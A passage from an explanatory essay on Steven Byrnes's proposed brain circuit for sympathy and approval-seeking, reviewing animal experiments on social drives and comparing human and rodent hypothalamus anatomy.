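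Only feelings can reach the brainstem in this way. The brainstem has circuits for displeasure and goosebumps but none for saxophones, so it cannot respond to the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. The theory therefore implies that innate social drives respond directly to what other people seem to feel, and to their beliefs only when those beliefs affect what they seem to feel.

One reader doubted that the thought "she is happy" has enough in common with being happy for this to work. If it did, the reader argued, people could reward themselves all day by pretending that others were happy. Byrnes answered that people cannot choose their beliefs so freely, although they sometimes talk themselves into thinking that a miserable friend is fine. He also thinks that merely wishing to believe this has no such effect, but he declined to publish his reasons, so this part of the reply is hard to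 assess.

### From a feeling to a reward

Two further signals turn the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether the reward is positive or negative, so a friend's pain is unpleasant and an enemy's is pleasant. The size of the reward depends on arousal, the brief jump in alertness that people feel when something important happens. Byrnes likes both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to his boss's moods because more seems to be at stake.

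He presents the circuit in diagrams, which reduce to something like this:

```
if a person is present, or an assessor responds to the thought of one:
    turn on the flag
    stop attending to one's own body for a moment
    feeling = output of the pleasure/displeasure assessor   (-1 to +1)
    liking  = friend-or-enemy setting                       (-1 to +1)
    arousal = current arousal                               (0 to 1)
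    reward  = arousal × liking × feeling
    leave the pleasure/displeasure assessor unchanged
```

Suppose a woman gets a message that a close friend abroad has broken his leg. She can't see or hear him, but the thought of him turns on the flag. If his apparent feeling is −0.8, her liking for him 0.9 and her arousal 0.5 (all invented numbers), the reward is 0.5 × 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.36. If she arranges better care and then imagines him in less pain, at −0.2, the reward rises to −0.09, so helping him feels like a relief.

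Thinking about something else would bring the reward to zero, which is better still. Byrnes accepts this consequence, and *Social drives 1* lists other ways people escape a sufferer's pain. They may see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as hardly a person, or persuade themselves that he is doing well. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone attends to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that anxiety holds people's attention, and that love, other social drives and imagined admiration all play a part. So even sympathy for a friend, the easiest case, may depend partly on a concern for reputation.

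Now suppose a young violinist plays for a teacher she admires, and afterward the teacher looks her in the eye and smiles. The teacher's apparent feeling is 0.6, the pupil's liking for the teacher is 0.8, and eye contact with someone so important raises the pupil's arousal to 0.9, so the reward is about 0.43. If the teacher winces instead, the reward is about −0.43. The same few lines of pseudocode cover both cases without any reference to reputation.

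Byrnes doesn't know exactly how the brain computes the friend-or-enemy setting. He guesses that it depends partly on whether good things happen around a person, so someone who brings food tends to become a friend. The old rewards play a smaller part here than in the theory of Atzil and colleagues, because food would help make someone a friend but wouldn't have to sustain the whole friendship. This could also explain why a child is still glad to see her grandmother after the sweets stop. Once the grandmother counts as a friend, her smiles are rewarding, and those rewards help keep her a friend.

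### Why the circuit would make people want approval

As described, the circuit rewards the violinist whenever her teacher is happy, even about the weather. Byrnes explains the desire for approval by arguing that the circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with her, turns to face her or walks up and says "hey", and that the other person is almost always thinking about her at those moments. He thinks detectors for being the target of attention are probably ancient, since a mouse should switch from hiding to running when a fox turns towards it.

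Suppose the teacher's pleasure brings the pupil an average reward of 0.1 when the teacher is busy elsewhere and 0.5 when the teacher is attending to her. Under the learning rule from the tofu-and-feta dispute, a learner with the features "teacher pleased" and "teacher pleased while attending to me" will settle on weights of 0.1 and 0.4, respectively. The first weight is a general wish for the teacher's happiness, and the second is close to a wish for the teacher's approval.

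It is not quite the same thing, because a teacher can also be pleased while hearing a pupil's good news about something other than the pupil's playing. Byrnes accepts this too. He thinks people enjoy delivering good news because the listener is pleased at that moment, and that any gain in prestige is incidental.

Although Byrnes attributes both motives to one circuit, he thinks the kindest people are not also the keenest on admiration. He explains this by differences in what sets off the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will learn mostly to want approval. Someone who reacts to every distant voice but avoids eye contact because it is overwhelming will learn more compassion than desire for approval. He thinks this second pattern is common among autistic people. His account also suggests that thrill-seekers, whose arousal tends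 to be low, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do, but he has not checked this.

Byrnes sorts the occasions on which the circuit fires into four streams of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or admired person** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to feel good about me |
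| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

These are names for groups of situations that would all involve the same neurons. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could explain them all, but he says that there was no particular reason to expect this, and that evolution could equally have produced several separate circuits. He suspects that a parallel circuit, which responds to another person's fear or submission, makes people want to be feared.

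*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives several reasons to think the desire for admiration is innate. Children want respect from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. He believes the desire is universal across cultures but varies greatly in strength between individuals, as sensitivity to pain does. He contrasts this variation with scratching an itch with the fingernails, which nearly everyone learns to do.

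This evidence is suggestive at best. A child who gets food and comfort from approving adults could learn to want approval early in any culture, and people differ in what they learn as well as in their drives. The Tom Hanks example is the hardest to explain by learned usefulness, but it also shows that arousal in Byrnes's theory must depend on how important a person feels to us, since the official matters more in practice.

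### Why the reward does not fade

Ordinary spillover fades because the predicted reward never comes. With Byrnes's circuit, seeing a happy friend produces a real reward. If the learner predicts a reward of 0.5 and receives 0.5, there is no error to correct, so the weights don't change.

In spillover, the brain generalises when it estimates how much reward to expect, and experience corrects the estimate. Byrnes's circuit generalises earlier, while the brain is computing the reward itself, which he describes as generalisation upstream of the reward signal. A thought can therefore be rewarding without any new event in the outside world. For example, someone might puzzle over an important person's remark for an hour, suddenly realise that it was a compliment, and feel a burst of pleasure.

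However, the assessor that recognises feelings also learns. It learned about pain from the girl's own burns, and it responds to Zoe's pain only because her pain and Zoe's involve some of the same concepts. If it kept learning while she watched Zoe, it would gradually stop responding, just as Millidge's reward model would. The last line of the pseudocode prevents this by pausing the learning. This pause is the special mechanism that spillover lacked, and both sympathy and the desire for approval depend on it to persist. Byrnes suggests several ways the brain might produce the pause, perhaps with the help of the chemical messenger acetylcholine, but he doesn't know which is right.

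### What it implies for distant strangers

A stranger who has done nothing good or bad should start near zero on the friend-or-enemy scale. Since the circuit multiplies by that setting, it produces almost no sympathy for the stranger, however much they suffer. Some strangers will evoke more sympathy than others. Byrnes guesses that people feel friendly towards anyone who resembles people who have improved their lives, and a photograph of a frightened child could raise both liking and arousal.

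The circuit does not track the number of victims. In a comment on *Social drives 1*, a reader pointed out that people often feel no more for many victims than for one, but speakers get more nervous in front of a larger audience. Byrnes replied that a speaker makes eye contact with one real person after another, which triggers the circuit repeatedly at full strength, while a news report of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from anything the innate detectors respond to.

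If the flood donor imagines the victims' distress at −0.9, with a liking of 0.1 and an arousal of 0.2, the reward is −0.018. If she imagines how pleased an admired friend would be to learn of her gift, with a feeling of 0.5, a liking of 0.8 and an arousal of 0.3, the reward is 0.12, more than six times as large in magnitude. These numbers are again invented, but Approval Reward will dominate unless people have an unusually warm attitude to strangers.

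Byrnes would not be surprised if a typical person's attention turned to how others see them 10,000 times a day, with a small reward each time. He thinks this continues even when they are sure that nobody will find out, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside would stay anxious even knowing it cannot escape. This is how he explains anonymous giving, which simpler learning theories could not explain. On his account, whether someone gives also depends on whom they admire. If a donor admired friends who thought it foolish to help foreigners, the same circuit would discourage her from doing so.

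The friend-or-enemy setting is flexible enough to weaken the theory's predictions. Byrnes, when asked why a soldier might pity a wounded enemy, said that the setting can flip within a second or two as attention shifts between aspects of a person. That may be true, but unless someone can measure the setting independently, the theory can explain pity and cruelty equally well.

### Where fairness comes from

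Byrnes expects human social instincts to explain the sense of fairness, but his circuit explains only parts of it. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, β measures how much a person dislikes having more than someone else. The circuit can explain why β would be positive towards friends, because a friend with a smaller share may be unhappy and upset with the person who took more. Towards strangers, β should be close to zero unless someone the person admires would disapprove.

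The circuit gives no such reason for a positive α, the dislike of having less. If a friend gets the larger share and enjoys it, her pleasure should be rewarding. Byrnes now thinks that envy comes from a drive that isn't specifically social. A child who sees Sally drinking juice thinks vividly of juice he can't have and feels frustrated, just as he would if a shortage had left none in his own lunch bag. He then associates Sally with the unpleasant feeling she caused and sees her as more of an "enemy". This could also explain why people refuse an offer of two dollars out of ten. Once they see the proposer as an enemy, his loss of eight dollars would be rewarding, so they would be refusing out of anger.

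Neither explanation contains a principle of equal shares. If a mother divides ten sweets between two children she loves equally, and one enjoys sweets far more than the other, sympathy would lead her to give that child more. Yet many parents would give five to each. Explaining the equal split requires both Approval Reward and a local norm of fairness. But Approval Reward can support almost any norm. According to Byrnes, it can make people honest or ruthless depending on whom they admire, and it makes thirteen-year-olds copy the fashions of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds. So it may explain why people follow a norm of equal sharing, but not how that norm arose.

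Punishment raises a similar problem. People criticise and punish those who break norms, even harmless ones about clothes. One reader objected that Approval Reward could keep such punishment going but not start it, because punishing a liar shows a commitment to honesty only if people already see punishment that way. In a society where nobody did, punishing would earn no approval, so nobody would begin.

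Byrnes replied with a two-step account. First, people come into conflict for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents can choose only one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice starts to treat Beth as an enemy and gets angry with her. Second, everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that people who are angry at someone usually dislike what that person is doing.

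That shared knowledge makes anger useful as a signal. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too, and Carol finds that thought rewarding. The same would work for a norm about wearing baggy jeans. The reader found the account plausible but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy setting changes, which Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out. If he is right, norm enforcement needs no drive of its own. An animal that gets angry at rivals would already have the basis for it, and might lack only the ability to work out what others infer from its anger.

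### Inherited whole, adjusted or new?

The proposal is compatible with all three hypotheses. Byrnes thinks rodents at least plausibly have the circuit, because rats sometimes help other rats selectively. But he notes that a simpler drive, such as a reward for hearing a happy squeak, could produce the same behaviour, and he has found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike. He also warns that human social instincts may differ from those of rats. As far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the neurons that would determine whether another individual is treated as a friend or an enemy.

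If humans inherited the whole circuit unchanged, the same-drives hypothesis would be true. A richer world model would let people recognise subtler feelings, think about absent friends and imagine what others think of them, and the circuit would reward them accordingly. But evolution could have altered the circuit at several points:

| Part | Possible change in humans | Likely effect | Hypothesis it would support |
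|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors for people | Stronger response to eye contact | More concern for reputation | Changed settings |
| Detectors for people | A detector for eye contact that apes lack | The same, but more abruptly | New circuit |
| Friend-or-enemy setting | A higher starting value for strangers | Sympathy beyond kin and friends | Changed settings |
| Arousal | A larger response to other people | All four streams become stronger | Changed settings |
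| Pause in learning | A connection that stops learning while the flag is on | Sympathy and the desire for approval persist instead of fading | New circuit |

A change in arousal would be especially hard to detect from anatomy. Byrnes thinks the brain's main arousal controller is the locus coeruleus, which has only about 30,000 neurons in humans, and a modest change in how strongly those neurons respond to faces would need no new cells or connections. He also attributes sociopathy to low arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and the desire for approval.

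Apes are an obvious objection to the view that the circuit is old and unchanged. They have large cortices and live among individuals they know well, so an inherited circuit should make them care about what their companions feel, including towards them. A defender could reply that apes understand too little of what others think about them. Experience could also matter. If the members of a species mostly stare before a fight, eye contact would come with signs of anger, and the same circuit would teach them to avoid attention instead of seeking it. But the more a defender relies on such differences in how animals treat one another, the more important it is to ask whether some inherited difference causes them.

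Byrnes is more confident about the detectors and assessors than about the pause in learning or the reading of other people's feelings, and he considers the complete circuit speculative and oversimplified. He also doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter. If nervous speakers looked at their audience more than calm ones, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding eye contact. He prefers an anatomical test, in which researchers would find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, trace its fibres to their targets, and study each target until they found the neurons that act as the flag.

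## Animal experiments on social drives and how fast they evolve

The anatomical test that Byrnes prefers would have to start in animals, because researchers cannot label particular neurons in a healthy person's hypothalamus and switch them off. Experimenters can also control how an animal grows up, which helps them separate what it inherited from what it learned. They have found simpler social drives, though not Byrnes's circuit, and they know something about what changed when one rodent species became more attached to its mate or young than related species.

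### Company as a reward in itself

In the 1950s most psychologists believed that babies love their mothers because mothers feed them. Harry Harlow (1958) doubted this in *The Nature of Love* because people go on loving their mothers long after they stop needing milk. Byrnes raises the same problem of persistence against spillover.

Harlow gave each of eight newborn macaque monkeys two heated artificial mothers, one made of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth and the other of bare wire mesh. Four monkeys got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother, contrary to what we would expect if attachment came from food. The monkeys that fed from the wire mother lost interest in it as they grew. When Harlow frightened the monkeys with a moving toy bear, they ran to the cloth mother regardless of which one had fed them.

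Eight monkeys is a small sample, but the preference for the soft mother was large and lasted through 165 days of testing. This rules out food as the main source of the attachment. The result conflicts less with the view of Atzil and colleagues, who think that infants value caregivers for warmth and soothing as well as food. But both mothers were warm, so warmth can't explain the preference either, and soft contact must have been rewarding in itself.

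To test whether the attachment would persist, Harlow also separated four of the monkeys from their artificial mothers and tested them for another six months. They still rushed to the cloth mother whenever they saw her. They hugged her at each reunion, which may have continued to reward them. In some later tests, he put her under a clear plastic box, where the monkeys could see her but not touch her. They stayed far calmer than when she was absent, so seeing her was valuable even without touch, at least during three-minute sessions.

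In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow described four infants that had no contact with any mother or other monkey for about eight months. When they were then introduced to the cloth mothers, they got much less reassurance from them than the other infants did. Monkeys seem to inherit a liking for soft contact, but they have to learn whom to get it from, and they may have to learn it early.

A cloth mother has no feelings, so a monkey's attachment to one doesn't show that it cares how its mother feels. Adult macaques can also bond with objects. Harvard Medical School reports that the neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone made eight observations of five macaques that had recently given birth and saw them bond with stuffed toys. This behavior suggests the sort of crude innate detector that Byrnes's theory requires.

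In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) traced a comparable drive to particular neurons in mice. They separated adult sisters for up to five days, then measured how long they interacted when reunited. The longer the separation, the more they interacted, much as a hungrier animal eats more. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

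In the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, Liu and colleagues found one group of neurons that was active when a mouse was alone and another that was active when it had company again. They then controlled the neurons with light:

- **Turning on the isolation neurons** made mice that already had company seek more contact. The mice avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant.
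- **Turning off the isolation neurons** made separated mice less eager for contact when they met again.
- **Turning on the reunion neurons** also made separated mice less eager for contact, and mice preferred the place where this happened.
- **Turning off the reunion neurons** did not prolong the reunion, possibly because the method reached only some of them or because something else also satisfies the need.

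Touch was the key signal. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider later sought as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. But when isolated mice ran thirty times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, they wanted less company afterwards, while a bare tunnel had no such effect.

Atzil and colleagues could not easily explain why company still soothes an adult that can feed itself. In mice, part of the answer seems to be that the hypothalamus treats touch as a separate need. These mice had grown up in company, so early experience may have helped tune the hypothalamic neurons that respond to isolation. Genes clearly matter too, because the six laboratory strains tested differed widely in how strongly they reacted to isolation. The FVB strain reacted much more than the common C57 strain. After three days of isolation, the two strains had similar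 numbers of these neurons, but the neurons were more active in FVB mice. So a social drive can vary in strength within a species without any new type of cell.

### Rats that free and feed their companions

Wanting company is different from wanting a companion to be well. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) made the best-known attempt to show the second motive in rodents, in *Helping a cagemate in need*. They locked one rat in a clear plastic tube whose door only a second, free rat could open. Most free rats learned to open it within days.

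In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) varied which rats the free rat knew. All the free rats were white Sprague-Dawley rats, and some of the trapped rats were black-hooded Long-Evans rats. Each free rat had one session a day for twelve or thirteen days and counted as an opener if it opened the door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

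| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own strain | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Only its own strain | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Only its own strain | Hooded stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lives with a hooded rat | That hooded cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Once lived with a hooded rat for about two weeks | Hooded stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Raised by hooded rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |
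| Raised by hooded rats from birth | Hooded stranger | 5 of 8 |

The last two rows suggest that rats are not born preferring their own strain. They helped the kind of rat they had lived with, and knowing one individual was enough to make them help strangers that resembled it. This fits Byrnes's guess that people feel friendly towards anyone who resembles those who have improved their lives. However, the groups were small, the fostered rats were more anxious than the others, and no rats were fostered within their own strain for comparison.

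The free rat may have wanted only company, since the two rats spent the rest of the hour together after the door opened. *Social familiarity and reinforcement value* concludes that the evidence now favours this explanation over empathy. In the 2011 experiment, rats kept opening the door even when they could not meet the freed rat, but they had already learned to open it. Two other groups found that untrained rats did not keep opening the door if the trapped rat escaped to a more distant chamber, as Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) recount in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*.

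A newer experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026), a divider kept the rats apart after every release. Five of eight rats still learned to free a cagemate, and four of eight learned to free a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, but none of the eight rats given an empty tube learned to open it. Inhibiting the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, made rats less friendly towards others but did not stop them from helping.

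If rats will free an unfamiliar kind of rat when they don't have to meet it, the bias in the 2014 results may have reflected whose company they wanted rather than whose distress bothered them. The bias would then be weaker evidence for a friend-or-enemy setting that controls sympathy. But with only eight rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias, and rats paired with strangers of an unfamiliar kind opened the door less consistently.

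It is also unclear whether the trapped rat is distressed. Nugroho and colleagues repeatedly locked rats in the same model of tube, and when the rats were later free to go anywhere, they spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. Rats burrow, so a tube may feel like a tunnel to them. When another group used a cylinder so tight that the trapped rat struggled, free rats avoided it and did not help. However, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, found that an anti-anxiety drug reduced helping. This suggests that free rats help partly because they are uneasy themselves, but it doesn't show whether they want to relieve their own unease or the trapped rat's distress.

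Food experiments can test whether rats help a partner without putting the partner in distress. In *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients*, Márquez and colleagues (2015) let a rat choose between a side of a maze where only it got food and a side where its partner got food too. The rat got the same food either way. Rats often chose to feed both, but only if the partner could show that it was trying to reach the food. In *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015) found that rats made this choice more often for a real partner than for a toy.

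The rats gave up nothing by being generous. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) looked for sharing that required a sacrifice and did not find it (*Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*). Márquez and colleagues also noted that the two rats investigated each other more after a selfish choice, and that this may have influenced later choices. A rat might therefore have been choosing the encounter it preferred, without wanting its partner to eat. Rats probably respond to the state of other rats, but a reaction to a few visible or audible signs could explain these results without Byrnes's more elaborate circuit.

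### Voles that bond and voles that don't

Prairie voles form long-lasting bonds with a mate, while the closely related montane voles are promiscuous. A bonded vole prefers its partner to strangers, is aggressive towards strangers and becomes distressed when it loses its partner, as *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* explains.

Prairie voles and montane voles have the same receptor for the hormone oxytocin, but it is distributed differently in their brains. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more of it in reward-related areas such as the nucleus accumbens, while montane voles have more in areas that control innate sexual behaviour. This looks like a clear example of a changed setting.

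Several experiments described in *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* seemed to confirm that the receptors cause the bond. Infusing oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles made them prefer a partner, and blocking its receptor with a drug prevented this. Females with extra receptors in the nucleus accumbens were friendlier to their partners and took more care of unfamiliar pups. In males, blocking a receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone, could prevent both the preference for a partner and the aggression towards strangers.

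Berendzen and colleagues (2023) then used gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor, and both males and females still bonded. In *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, members of the team call this surprising. Other systems may have taken over while the voles were developing, which could not happen when a drug suddenly blocks the receptor in an adult. The drugs in the earlier experiments may also have affected vasopressin receptors. In either case, finding more of a receptor in one species does not prove that the receptor causes a difference in behaviour. The same is true of receptor maps of humans and other apes.

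The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, which Byrnes puts in the Learning Subsystem. More oxytocin receptors there might make a vole learn more from time with its mate, even if its hypothalamus and brainstem produced the same rewards as a montane vole's. A search of only the Steering Subsystem for changed settings would miss such a difference.

### Deer mice and the genetics of parental care

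North American deer mice (genus *Peromyscus*) allow a more direct test of inheritance. Most species are promiscuous, and the fathers do little for their young. But *Post-mating parental behavior trajectories differ across four species of deer mice* (Khadraoui, Merritt and colleagues, 2022) notes that monogamy with care from both parents has evolved at least twice in the group. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* explains that one monogamous species, the oldfield mouse, can interbreed with a promiscuous one, *Peromyscus maniculatus*.

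Because the two species can interbreed, geneticists can breed hybrids over two generations, which shuffles their DNA, and then look for stretches that go with better or worse parenting. Bendesky and colleagues (2017) did this and, according to *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, linked differences in parents' nest building to just two regions of the genome, one of which contains the vasopressin gene. That gene was about three times as active in the hypothalamus of the promiscuous species, whose parents build less. A later comparison of individual cells in the preoptic area found four cell types that differed in abundance between the two species. Three of these had known links to parenting, including the neurons that make vasopressin and oxytocin.

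The findings so far are good evidence for changed settings, since both species have the same cell types in different proportions. But Niepoth and colleagues (2024) found a new cell type in the oldfield mouse, in the adrenal gland rather than the brain. These cells convert the hormone progesterone into a related hormone that promotes parental care. A new cell type can therefore change a social motive by adjusting the chemical signals that an old brain circuit receives. This case falls between the changed-settings and new-circuit hypotheses, and a map of the brain's wiring would not reveal its cause.

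Hormones can adjust the same circuits during an animal's life. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, studied a group of preoptic neurons that both male and female mice use to care for pups. Male hormones alter these neurons in a way that promotes attacks on pups. In nursing mothers, other neurons that respond to the hormone prolactin boost the same group and increase care. Evolution might therefore change an animal's motives considerably just by changing how much of a hormone it makes or how strongly its neurons respond.

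### A new behaviour from the cortex's wiring

A species can also acquire a new social behaviour through a change in what the cortex controls. Alston's singing mouse, from Central America, sings for up to sixteen seconds, and two mice often take turns singing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *These Singing Mice Squeak Back and Forth—and Don't Interrupt*. Laboratory mice make ultrasonic calls when they meet, but researchers have no clear evidence that these mice take turns. The singing mouse's turn-taking depends on the part of its motor cortex that controls the face and mouth.

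To find out what had changed, Isko, Harpole and colleagues (2026), in *Specific expansion of motor cortical projections in a singing mouse*, used a virus to give each neuron in this area its own RNA barcode. The barcode travels along the neuron's fibres, so sequencing tissue from other parts of the brain shows where those fibres go. They mapped more than 76,000 neurons and found no new destinations, but many more neurons reached two of the existing ones, an auditory area and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that controls calls. In their earlier preprint, *Selective expansion of motor cortical projections in the evolution of vocal novelty* (2024), 14% of neurons of the relevant type reached the auditory area in singing mice, compared with 5% in laboratory mice. For the periaqueductal grey, the figures were 40% and 12%.

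This result complicates the choice between the three hypotheses. A wiring change in the cortex may make a new social behaviour possible without changing any reward, and such a change is not simply a richer world model. Human speech, which makes gossip, praise and explicit rules possible, could have arisen in a similar way. But the wiring does not explain why a singing mouse wants to sing. Isko and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the brain may also have changed, and any of those changes could have altered the motive.

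### From rodents to humans

The human and chimpanzee lines split about six or seven million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 240,000 to 280,000 generations. Mice with two generations a year would reach that number in 120,000 to 140,000 years, so comparing the species in years overstates how much opportunity human evolution had. Still, if a few regions of the genome can substantially change how a mouse cares for its young, a quarter of a million generations was probably enough for some human social drives to become stronger or respond to new triggers.

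That does not mean they did. Biologists study these rodents because their behaviour differs so much, and pairs of species with the same drives attract less attention. The singing mouse and the laboratory mouse also diverged about 25 million years ago, nearly four times as long ago as humans and chimpanzees did, so comparing them reveals little about how fast such a change can happen.

Some striking differences in behavior are not inherited. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes island and mainland deer mice that differ greatly in aggression. When researchers raised the offspring of wild mice in the same laboratory, they found no inherited difference. Part of the difference between human and chimpanzee motives could also be uninherited. Researchers can't settle this by crossing the two species or raising both in truly identical conditions, so they have to rely on less direct evidence.

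The rodent drives also mostly concern individuals an animal can touch or smell. If similar drives changed during human evolution, the change might at first have affected only how people treated their mates, children and companions. The flood donor would still need a human world model to feel anything for people she has only read about. The changed-settings hypothesis may therefore have to include much of the same-drives hypothesis.

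### Reputation and norms

We can learn little from rodent experiments about the desire to be well thought of. The most relevant is probably the repeated donation game, in which a rat can give food to a partner that has or hasn't helped before. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* reports that rats give more to partners that previously helped them get food, even when they can't see those partners. To do this, a rat must remember how its partner treated it, but it need not care what the partner thinks of it.

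A test of reputation would need a third rat that watches the others and later chooses which of them to feed. The experimenter would check whether rats were more generous when this observer was watching, and whether they remained so after it lost the power to feed them. A positive result would be hard to interpret, since the observer's presence might change a rat's behavior simply by exciting or frightening it.

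Norms are even harder to test, because they involve bystanders who object when one individual mistreats another. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 studies and sorted their tasks into cooperation, helping and sharing, none of which requires a bystander to punish anyone. If rats failed a task that did require this, it might be only because they didn't understand that anyone had broken a norm.

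## The human hypothalamus and brainstem compared with those of other species

Rodent drives can evolve quickly, but to learn whether human drives did, researchers have to compare human brains with those of other species. The first places to look are the hypothalamus and brainstem, the main parts of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. The three hypotheses lead to different expectations about what anatomists should find there. (In the table, a nucleus is a compact group of neurons.)

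| What anatomists compare | Same drives | Changed settings | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About what one would expect for an ape | A few nuclei might be slightly larger or smaller | An extra nucleus is possible, but a new circuit could also be tiny |
| Cell types | Every type has a counterpart in apes | The same types in different proportions | A type that apes lack |
| Gene expression | Matching cells use nearly the same genes | Genes for signals and receptors are more or less active | New cells have a pattern of their own |
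| Receptors | The same places and similar densities | Different densities, or receptors on other existing cells | Receptors on cells that apes lack |
| Wiring | The same connections, perhaps with more fibres arriving from a larger cortex | The same connections with more fibres or stronger synapses | A connection that apes lack |

Some differences must exist whichever hypothesis is true. For example, the hypothalamus helps control sweating and puberty, and humans sweat more than chimpanzees and reach puberty later. The same-drives hypothesis rules out only differences that alter social rewards, and anatomists can seldom tell from dead tissue what a difference does.

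### Size

The human brain and spinal cord together weigh about 1,400 grams, roughly three times as much as a chimpanzee's (Sousa, Meyer and colleagues, 2017, *Evolution of the Human Nervous System Function, Structure, and Development*). The cortex and the white matter beneath it make up about 82% of that weight and contain some 16 billion neurons. The cerebellum makes up 10% and contains 69 billion. Everything else weighs about 110 grams and contains about 700 million neurons, less than 1% of the total. The spinal cord accounts for 30 of those grams, which leaves roughly 80 for the hypothalamus, brainstem, thalamus and other deep structures.

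Much of the brain's growth in human evolution was in the cortex. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, a difference of some 8 billion (Lancaster, 2024, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*). It is less certain whether some parts of the cortex grew more than others. *Strategies for Explaining Species Difference in Human/Ape Comparative Neuroanatomy* (August, 2020) describes a study in which the prefrontal cortex's share of the grey matter was 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and 1.9 times as large as in macaques. In an older study, the human frontal lobe as a whole was no larger than expected for an ape with a human-sized brain.

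These figures don't show whether the hypothalamus itself grew or shrank, although the much larger cortex and small remainder they describe seem to favour the same-drives hypothesis. A structure's share of the brain can fall without the structure shrinking. If the hypothalamus had stayed the same size while the rest of the brain tripled, its share would have fallen by about two-thirds. The figure of 700 million neurons also covers too many structures to isolate a change in the hypothalamus.

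The volume of a brain region is a poor guide to its function. The locus coeruleus, Byrnes's candidate for the arousal controller, contains about one in three million of the brain's neurons. Doubling it could strengthen every reward in his social circuit while adding almost nothing to the brain's weight. A drive can also change without any difference in cell numbers, as in the two mouse strains that reacted very differently to isolation. Brain scans are unlikely to help much, because researchers have to identify regions on them by landmarks large enough to see.

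### The human hypothalamus, cell by cell

Until recently, most detailed knowledge of the hypothalamus came from rodents. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, made an atlas of the human one. They extracted cell nuclei from the frozen brains of eight donors and read the RNA in each nucleus to see which genes the cell was using. Data from three more donors in an earlier study brought the total to 433,369 cells, including 166,475 neurons. A program sorted the cells into clusters with similar gene activity, 452 at the finest level. To locate the clusters, the team also measured gene activity in nine thin sections of hypothalamus from seven donors.

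To compare these neurons with those of mice, Tadross and colleagues kept only the genes that both species have. They used a neural network to summarise the gene activity of each human and mouse neuron as a short list of numbers, then averaged these lists within each cluster. They counted a human cluster as matching a mouse cluster if their averages were strongly correlated.

Of the 413 human clusters of neurons, 131 (32%) had no match in mice, and 70 of the 320 mouse clusters had no match in humans. The two atlases did not cover exactly the same parts of the hypothalamus, which accounts for some of the unmatched clusters. Uneven sampling can't explain all of them, because 30 of 91 human clusters (33%) still had no match in a middle region that both atlases had sampled well.

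The number of clusters also depends on how many cells researchers collect. The mouse atlas included 5,244 AgRP neurons, which make animals hungry, and the program divided them into five clusters. The human atlas had only 373 neurons in its main AgRP cluster, which matched all five mouse clusters. Tadross and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the mouse neurons are more complex, since a program can find finer divisions when it has more cells. An unmatched cluster is therefore weaker evidence of a new cell type than it may appear.

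Even cells that did match often differed in the signals they can receive:

| Neurons | Humans | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| POMC neurons, which reduce appetite | The main group has active genes for both the leptin and the GLP-1 receptor | Separate groups have one or the other |
| The same neurons | No sign of the receptors for two gut hormones, cholecystokinin and bombesin | Both receptors |
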